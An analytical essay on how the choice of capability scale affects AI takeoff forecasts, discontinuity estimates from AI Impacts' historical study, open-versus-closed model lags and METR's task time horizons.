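If every new system can do whatever its predecessors could, any set of positive weights ranks the systems in the same order, so switching weights changes the scale but not the order. The level that was 15% by value is 22% by hours. A forecast survives the switch if we convert the 20% mark along with everything else, but not if we keep the number 20 and let it refer to a different level.

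In a larger example from Davidson's results, the median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% was 4.3 years for software and hardware research, compared with 2.9 years for the whole economy. Many of the simulations assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. In those simulations, AI already does most of that research by the time it can do 20% of all work, so progress is fast when the economy-wide period begins. The research period begins earlier, while people still do most of the research.

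Davidson acknowledges that the share would be hard to measure and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing. Fixing the weights at their 2020 values prevents later price changes from changing the threshold, but it also gives no weight to work invented after 2020.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, avoids percentages by defining milestones through choices a company would make. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, which comes later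 still, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
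| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

By November all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. The main reason was a new estimate of how much AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

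The difference between the median dates for two milestones need not be the median time between them, because the later milestone may follow more quickly in futures where the earlier one comes late. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader puts Kokotajlo's August median for top-expert-dominating AI at November 2028, a year after his median for the Automated Coder, but his median for the time between the two could differ from a year. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later than his median for top-expert-dominating AI, although the Superhuman AI Researcher is the weaker milestone and ought to come first.

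Halstead adjusted the length of takeoff directly. The group's model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips, which would shorten long takeoffs, so Halstead capped many of the simulated takeoffs at ten, five or two years. Halstead's part of the August update sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because real research may contain sequential steps that the model omits.

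In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch those 12 months to about 18. They later raised the figure to 75%, which gives 16 months. This adjustment needs no capability scale if reality lags the scenario by the same factor at every level. But the 65% was an average over several kinds of prediction, and the progress they graded came before the takeoff.

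A forecast date keeps its meaning when the capability scale changes, even if the method that produced it depends on the scale. One of Kokotajlo's calculations uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. He puts it at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If uplift itself grew exponentially instead, starting from the same value and rising at the same speed today, it would double every ten months and take 33 months to reach 20. That would give May 2029, a year later solely because of the choice of curve. Kokotajlo's group prefers the faster-growing curve because its model of how coding tasks become automated produces roughly that shape.

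### A takeoff with a half-way point

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. Gan assigns numbers between the milestones using a capability index, F, which is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, F takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, a figure Gan borrows from an AI Futures Project scenario. F reaches one half after about 15 months, so the second half takes about 3 months.

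The total is 18 months on every scale, but the split between the first and second halves depends on where the index reaches one half. Replacing F with F² keeps both ends the same, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but the new index reaches one half only when F is 0.71. Its first half takes 16.8 months and its second takes 1.2. The index (1 − 10^(−F))/0.9 also runs from 0 to 1 and preserves the ranking, but its first half takes 11.2 months and its second takes 6.8.

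That last index also removes one of the model's most striking features. Gan assumes that progress follows

dF/dt = θ · 10^F · √(research compute),

where θ is a constant. For the same research compute, progress at F = 1 is therefore ten times as fast as at F = 0, because more capable models are better at research. On the new index the factor 10^F cancels, and with the same compute, progress is equally fast at every level. What remains is the growth in compute. The tenfold difference compares speeds at two different levels, so the index determines its size.

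At any given capability level, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. This square-root relationship holds under every smooth rescaling of capability because it compares speeds at the same level. Gan observes that the paper's general results hold for any continuous, positive function in place of 10^F.

The numerical forecasts also need evidence about how knowledge spreads at different sizes of gap. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan takes both durations from the same AI Futures Project scenario and fits the model to them, assuming that knowledge spreading from the leader closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. The fitted share is about a tenth. The model then forecasts that if both countries pause for two years while their computing power keeps growing, the catch-up time falls to 5.7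 months. Unlike those two durations, this forecast can depend on the index, because a gap is a difference between two values of F. Someone who assumed a fixed share of the gap on another index could match the same two durations and still get a different catch-up time after the pause. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

### Measuring takeoff in work done

People care about the length of takeoff largely because of what they could do in that time. The forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring this directly, by how much useful work humanity can do on AI alignment between human-level AI and superintelligence. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

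In the post's scenario, people reach human-level AI by simulating human beings whose values stay intact. The simulated people could think much faster than we do, so humanity might keep control of a takeoff that lasted only a few days. A less exotic example is automation that makes every computer scientist 100 times as effective. If 1,000 researchers work at today's pace through an 18-month takeoff, they do 1,500 researcher-years of work. If they are 100 times as effective in a two-month takeoff, they do the equivalent of almost 17,000 researcher-years, or about eleven times as much work in one-ninth of the time.

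The work done between the milestones can be measured without a capability scale, because the milestones determine when counting starts and stops. But this requires a scale on which amounts of useful work can be added, and a ranking of research projects doesn't provide one. The post suggests two rough measures: the number of AI safety papers published between the milestones, and total human output in that time. Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor result, and AI systems could inflate the count by writing papers themselves. Total output includes work unrelated to research, such as haircuts, and measuring it involves all the difficulties of price indices.

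A commenter on the post raised two further problems. People's capacity for work can change enormously in a crisis, as industrial production did in the Second World War, so nobody can predict how much work will get done in a given period. Nobody knows how much alignment work would be enough, either. The commenter concluded that, without knowing either amount, we should simply want more time.

Gan's model shows one way to define a unit. Each unit of safety knowledge divides the danger at any given capability level by e, about 2.7, so two research results are equal if they reduce danger by the same factor. At the model's normal rate of safety research, an 18-month takeoff adds 1.55 units, which cuts the danger at the final level to about 21% of what it would be without that research. Adding a 12-month pause in which safety research continued at that rate would cut it to about 8%. Using such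 a unit in practice would require researchers to estimate the risk from an AI system with and without a piece of safety research. Gan instead chose the rate at which knowledge accumulates so that the model would reproduce the risk figures in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

Calendar time would still matter even if we had a good measure of work. Bostrom's case for the safety of a slow takeoff rests partly on governments having time to react, and a hundredfold increase in programmers' output doesn't make a parliament pass laws a hundred times as fast. Baumann allows for this by distinguishing "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of economic growth, from "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. The same takeoff could be long in economic time and short in political time.

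## Jumps measured in years of earlier progress: the AI Impacts study

One new AI system could pass several milestones at once if it were much better than its predecessor. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 historical trends to learn how often technologies have made such jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that jumps in different technologies, such as bridges and bombs, could be compared.

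### How the researchers counted the years

AI Impacts researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from readers hoping to win a bounty, and some from image searches for steep graphs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers then looked for measures with usable data and favoured those that seemed likely to contain a jump.

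For each data point, they estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then. They assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. The earlier rate was the average between the first and last points of whatever period a researcher judged relevant. They then calculated

years early = (new level − previous level) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the previous level).

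In the study's example, a measure rises by 2 units a year until it reaches 600, then reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the levels. If a measure stagnates for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the formula gives zero.

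Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps were unremarkable, because the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that any new point would probably have missed the trend line. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if they judged that it clearly broke an established trend. Ten events caused robust jumps of over a hundred years, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

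About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a robust jump equal to more than a hundred years of earlier progress. AI Impacts intends such frequencies as a baseline for AI, which other evidence can raise or lower. But because the researchers looked for jumps, they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

We may learn more about AI from the causes of the jumps than from their frequency. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles per hour. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But planes couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for Atlantic crossings therefore reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement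 all at once. An AI system could have a similar effect on a job if it steadily improved at most of the work but lacked one essential ability until the end.

### AlexNet on three scales

One of the cases is AlexNet, a neural network entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. In this yearly competition, programs labelled photographs, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

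AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump on three scales. The calculation goes as follows:

| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

The researchers prefer the second and third scales because they expect cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% to be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. All three results are below their ten-year threshold, so they don't count AlexNet as a discontinuity.

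Two earlier competitions, however, are too few to show which scale to use, because any two points lie on a straight line whatever the scale. On the scale 1/error³, AlexNet is 11 years early and passes the threshold. The researchers found that a reciprocal cube fitted the history of ship sizes well, so this scale may be less contrived than it looks.

### A series with three answers

Suppose the best AI system scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, then 64 the year after. How many years ahead of the earlier trend is the score of 64?

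| Assumed trend | Progress in the last year, at the earlier rate | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 2 years | 1 |
| Straight line through the last gain (8 points a year) | 48/8 = 6 years | 5 |
| Straight line through the average gain (3.75 points a year) | 48/3.75 = 12.8 years | 11.8 |

Most people would choose doubling because it fits the first five scores exactly. But if the scores only rank the systems, that pattern depends partly on how someone chose the numbers, and they could have labeled the same five levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

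Even the first five scores and a rule for extrapolating them don't determine how early or late the new system is. No earlier system scored above 16, so we can stretch or compress the scale above 16 without changing any earlier score. A smooth rescaling that keeps the systems in the same order could turn 64 into 32, which is exactly what the doubling trend predicts. If it turned 64 into 17 instead, the new system would be almost a year late, and if it turned 64 into a million, the system would be about 15 years early.

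The formula gives the same result whatever unit is used. A bridge is as many years early in feet as in metres, because changing the unit multiplies the jump and the earlier gains by the same factor. But a rescaling that stretches some parts of the scale more than others changes the ratio of the jump to the earlier gains, and therefore the number of years.

If a forecaster had predicted that systems would reach this level in year 6, and they reached it in year 5, the systems were a year early on every scale. Without such a forecast, we can call them early only if we assume that the trend would have kept its shape on one particular scale. People who called Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "above trend" needed the same assumption, as does anyone who says this of a new model.

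### The Great Eastern

That assumption is still needed when a scale has a true zero and a meaningful unit, as tonnage does. The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger ship of 1858, had a capacity of 22,990 tons by "builder's old measurement", an older British formula based on a ship's length and width. That was about six times the capacity of the Royal Navy's largest battleship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the ship 416 years ahead of one trend and 11 years ahead of another.

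The researchers had no long record for ships in general, so they used the Navy's battleships as a stand-in. The larger figure assumes that ships had been growing exponentially. But the battleships' tonnage fitted a different curve well,

tonnage = (c · year + d)^(−1/3),

where c and d are constants. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the tonnage becomes infinite. A ship of any size at all would therefore have been due by 1869, so nothing built in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. This is singular growth, and it greatly limits how many years early a jump can be. Real ships stopped following the curve, of course, but a forecaster in 1858 could not have learned that from the earlier data.

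For some jumps the choice of curve matters less. Grace reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, per unit of weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Based on these rough figures, the bomb came about 5,600 years early on an exponential trend and 3 million years early on a linear one. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 500, but both are far more than a century, so the bomb counts as a large jump either way.

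We can also measure how long the *Great Eastern*'s size records lasted. No ship was longer until 1899, none had a higher gross tonnage until 1901, and none could carry more passengers until 1913. These waits of 41, 43 and 55 years differ because length, tonnage and passenger capacity rank ships differently. Changing the scale of any one measure wouldn't change its wait, which depends only on which ship was bigger. The waits reflect economics as well as technology, since the *Great Eastern* lost money and shipbuilders had little reason to try to beat it.

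### How far open models trail closed ones

The same method can measure the lag between two groups of AI systems. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them, while *closed* models are available only through their developers. An open model's lag is how much earlier a closed model reached the same level of capability. Rescaling capability doesn't change this lag or any other time between two level crossings. Both crossings have already happened, so measuring the lag requires no extrapolation.

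In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

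Differences in score spacing can't explain why one lag is twice as long as the other. But general benchmarks and cybersecurity tests measure different abilities, so they can rank the same models differently. For example, a developer that keeps material about cyberattacks out of its training data can lengthen its lag in cybersecurity without much effect on its lag elsewhere. The dates matter too, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after Epoch's estimate.

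The lag can also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. This may be because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

The matching rule matters when no closed model has exactly the same score as the open model. Suppose closed models score 50 in January and 60 in July, and an open model scores 55 in October. If we match the open model to the first closed model that was at least as good, the lag is three months. If we instead assume that closed models improved steadily from 50 to 60, they reached 55 in April, and the lag is six months. The second answer depends on the spacing of the scores, but it stays between three and nine months under any rescaling, because the open model still ranks between the two closed ones.

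*How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each record-setting open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on an index of many benchmarks. The lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months. Such figures can show that open models now match closed ones sooner, but not that the gap in capability has shrunk. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index. Rescaling the index would change the 8-point gap but not the four-month lag.

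A lag describes past progress, so open models that are three months behind in December may take longer than three months to match December's best closed model if their progress slows.

### Which jumps exist on every scale

If capability rises continuously, an order-preserving rescaling can create a jump. For example, adding 100 to every score above 50 keeps the ranking but makes the curve jump when a system passes 50. Continuous order-preserving rescalings can neither create nor remove a jump. If we allow only those, whether a curve contains a jump depends on the systems, not the scale.

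AI developers, however, release finished models at intervals, so the record for the best available model rises in steps, and every new record is a jump on every scale. Outsiders can see a jump even if the developer watched the model improve gradually during training. Calling a release a jump is therefore true but uninformative without a standard for the jump's size.

One standard that uses only order is to count the separately observed levels that the release skipped. Suppose testers have also measured human experts at 12, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 in the series that ends in 64. The step from 8 to 16 skipped one expert's level, and the step from 16 to 64 skipped five. Order-preserving rescalings don't change these counts, so the last step skipped more levels on all of them.

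However, the counts depend on whom the testers measured. If they had added twenty experts with levels between 8 and 16, the earlier step would have skipped 21 levels and looked much larger than the later one. So the list has to be fixed before the release, and the result describes the jump only relative to that list. Go ranks are a ready-made list with the same problem. Yudkowsky was impressed that Go programs had climbed from strong amateur to top professional rank within about four years. Christiano answered that professional ranks are much closer together in playing strength than amateur ones. Counting ranks avoids measuring those distances, but it treats a small step between professionals as equal to a large one between amateurs.

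### Measures picked afterwards

Yudkowsky also objects that past progress often looks smooth only because people choose the measure in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Someone later finds the right measure and shows that the AI was improving at the same rate all along.

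Yudkowsky has a point, because every continuous rising curve is a straight line on some scale, so finding that scale afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the curve. But claims of abruptness have the same weakness when they rest on a scale chosen afterwards.

People have even more freedom when they choose which quantity to measure. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, saying that some graph of destruction against spending would surely make even the atomic bomb look like ordinary progress.

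Earlier in the same exchange, Yudkowsky had suggested that people who like smooth graphs can go and find industries that have them. Christiano replied that, as far as he could tell, nobody had handpicked the smooth examples. People had looked at all the examples they could find, and he asked Yudkowsky to name a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of jump he expected from AI. The historical study gives Christiano some support, because AI Impacts looked for jumps and still found none of more than ten years in 18 of its 38 trends. Some of the largest jumps also had little practical importance. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure, and the Paris Gun, a German cannon that set an altitude record in the First World War, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The transatlantic telegraph is harder to dismiss, because it cut the time to send a short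 message from over a week to less than a day.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about Go, where Christiano could point to a graph from 2014, before AlphaGo, that showed programs improving by about one "stone" a year since 1980. Stones are traditionally the head start given to a weaker player, and Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen them as the measure because they made progress look predictable. Christiano explained that a stone here meant a fixed difference in Elo rating, and worked out the jump in Elo. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in 5, which made it 11 years early. Some of this came from faster hardware, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate its lead. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years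 early, but settled on about ten.

So a measure that predated the event did show a jump, about as large as the smallest that AI Impacts counts. Christiano thinks investment explains it. Individual programmers had written most Go programs until DeepMind, Google's AI company, assigned a large team to the problem. He argues that when many companies are already spending heavily on a technology, they find the easy improvements early, and large jumps become rare.

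Yudkowsky doubts that all this spending will go to the right approach. The Wright brothers built their plane while others spent far more on other ways to travel, and AlphaGo's makers succeeded although companies had invested billions in other kinds of software. On this view, the decisive AI system could be a strange prototype at the edge of a well-funded field. Once that system exists, historians could test the view without a capability scale by adding up how much people had already spent on the same approach.

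## METR's task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR has applied the measure to new models since, and because it chose the measure before those results came in, it can't be accused of choosing it in hindsight. People who call AI progress exponential often point to METR's graph of these horizons.

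### How METR measures a horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the 228 software tasks that METR was using in early 2026. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and a program scores each attempt. METR first times recruited software engineers, usually collecting about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task with one success in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead.

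METR then runs each AI model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records the successes. The time the model takes doesn't count. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's probability of success p to the human time t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where α and β are numbers estimated from the model's results. At the 50% point the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = α/β. The t that solves this equation is the model's horizon.

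Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the odds fall by a factor of four each time task length quadruples. All three results lie on one logistic curve. The model's 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes and its later model o3 has a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the exponential growth that appears when it plots horizons against release dates is an empirical finding, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

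### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies them by 3.3 each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's January 2026 estimates that horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days).

METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its task suite was nearly saturated and that stronger models would require longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about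 a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, and they did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to code by rewarding it when a program confirms that its answer works, but they have no such check on whether a research direction was a good choice. Horizons may therefore grow faster on tasks that a program can score than on other work.

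The gap may be large even within AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Each horizon is specific to a set of tasks, so "AI can do a week of work" is too broad a conclusion from METR's result.

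### Exponential in minutes, linear in log-odds

The claim that the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months is about human working time, so, like claims about GDP, it does not depend on the scale used for capability. The claim that AI capability doubles every 3.6 months also assumes that capability is proportional to the horizon. If capability is instead proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the same models show linear progress.

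METR's own formula gives no reason to prefer one of these scales. If h is a model's horizon, we can rewrite the formula as

odds of success = (h/t)^b,

where b depends on the slope β. In the example above b is 1, so a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task. This is the chess formula with tasks in place of opponents. The horizon corresponds to a player's Bradley–Terry strength (up to the power b), and its logarithm corresponds to the Elo rating. METR's graph therefore leaves the same choice open between linear and exponential progress.

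Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability on a scale where the log-odds of success depend on ability minus task difficulty. After they chose the best-fitting zero and unit for this scale, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). An analyst who plotted these abilities over time would draw nearly the same line as METR, but the vertical axis would mark equal steps of ability, so the growth would look linear instead of exponential.

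Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in the horizon may not be equal increases in difficulty. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, their models predicted success on unseen tasks better. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

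The claim that time horizons are growing super-exponentially has the same weakness. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If doubling times keep shrinking, the horizon in minutes grows faster than exponentially. Some forecasters extend such curves to an infinite horizon at a finite date, but even these curves are straight lines on a suitable scale.

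### Lewis's objection to reading horizons as capability

In the forum post *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (4 August 2026), Gregory Lewis works out what follows if we treat a minute of horizon as a unit of capability. By METR's figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. The upgrade added 426 minutes, so it would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

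Measuring horizons in hours or adding a constant to each one doesn't change how large one step is relative to another, but taking logarithms does. The horizon doubles 6.2 times from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5, and 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so on a log scale the later step shrinks to about a fifth of the earlier one.

Lewis admits the example is a little unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and the uncertainty is large for horizons this long. At 80% success, the upgrade adds only 40% as much as all earlier progress combined. But the upgrade from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives the same odd result at both 50% and 80% success, and in any series that more than doubles at each step, the latest step adds more than all earlier progress combined.

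Lewis also suggests why horizons might grow exponentially even if capability doesn't. Perhaps the time a person needs for a task is itself exponential in the task's difficulty, roughly

time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

Suppose each unit of difficulty multiplies the time people need by ten, and AI models master tasks one unit harder each year. The horizon then grows from 1 minute to 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, even though the difficulty of the tasks they master rises steadily. The exponential growth would come from how people slow down on harder tasks. Psychologists already use similar models of completion times, in which a more able person is faster by a constant factor. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the engineers it hired to measure how long tasks take. Lewis doubts that a tenfold difference in time means a tenfold difference in ability.

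This shows that a logarithmic reading is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a linear one. Lewis grants that time could be the right measure of capability and that our intuitions could be logarithmic, as our sense of brightness roughly is. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. But the evidence linking task length to usefulness is weak. In 2025 and 2026, horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while the measured effect of AI help in METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, the latter with many caveats.

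The length of a task depends on whom METR times, but the trend in time horizons mostly does not. If all the engineers had been ten times as fast, every task and every horizon would be a tenth as long, and the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

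An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. If METR's better engineers tended to take the harder tasks, the times METR recorded for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than its graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### Forecasts in hours can fail

The best reply to Lewis is that a forecast in hours doesn't need a capability scale. If a forecaster predicts a 40-hour horizon by December, METR can check the prediction by running models on tasks that people have already done.

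Such forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but they did not. Early in 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November, the horizon was about one or two work weeks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. If METR's latest doubling time is right, growth had not slowed by November.

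Ge, Bastani and Bastani made a more pessimistic forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025 to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that accelerates and then levels off. Its inflection point, where it stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

The sigmoid's inflection point is a poor subject for debate because it depends on the scale. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve bends downwards from the beginning and has no inflection point. The ceiling does not depend on the scale, since a horizon that never exceeds four hours also never exceeds the corresponding level on any other scale.

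We can estimate that ceiling because a sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the curve levels off at around four. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had a horizon of almost five hours. Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours, and by November 2026 the horizon was about ten times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, but even if we divide a 40-hour horizon by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the result is still more than four times the ceiling.

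Ge and colleagues also built a model in which a horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training to reason step by step, each following its own sigmoid. Its forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. In its November update, METR found that horizons were still doubling, so there is no sign of that plateau yet either.

Ge and colleagues said that they were not trying to produce a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and their own fit illustrates this. It minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of minutes. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4, and 176 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160. In minutes, the squared errors are 16 and 256, so the second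 counts 16 times as much as the first. In logarithms, the first counts about 50 times as much as the second. The shape of a curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of recent models.

### The scale as an assumption about next year

Forecasters must still decide which quantity to extend. Suppose the horizon was 4 hours a year ago and is 40 hours today, which is about what a doubling time of 3.6 months implies. Both figures are facts about tasks and people. The forecast for next year depends on what we expect to keep rising by equal amounts:

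| What rises by equal amounts each year | Horizon next year | Time until the horizon reaches a work month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 76 hours | 3.5 years |
| Square root of hours | 113 hours | 1.5 years |
| Logarithm of hours | 400 hours | 7 months |

Each row of the table is a specific forecast that METR could check, so the choice of scale acts as a testable hypothesis about the future. Which scale measures "true" capability no longer matters, because a scale can be excellent for extrapolation without measuring it.

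So far, extrapolating the logarithm of the time horizon has been more accurate than extrapolating the horizon itself. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 4 minutes, and o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. Extending a straight line through these two points to November 2026 gives 3.2 hours if the horizon is plotted in minutes and 23 hours if its logarithm is plotted. The actual figure was about 40 hours, which is less than twice the logarithmic prediction but about twelve times the linear one.

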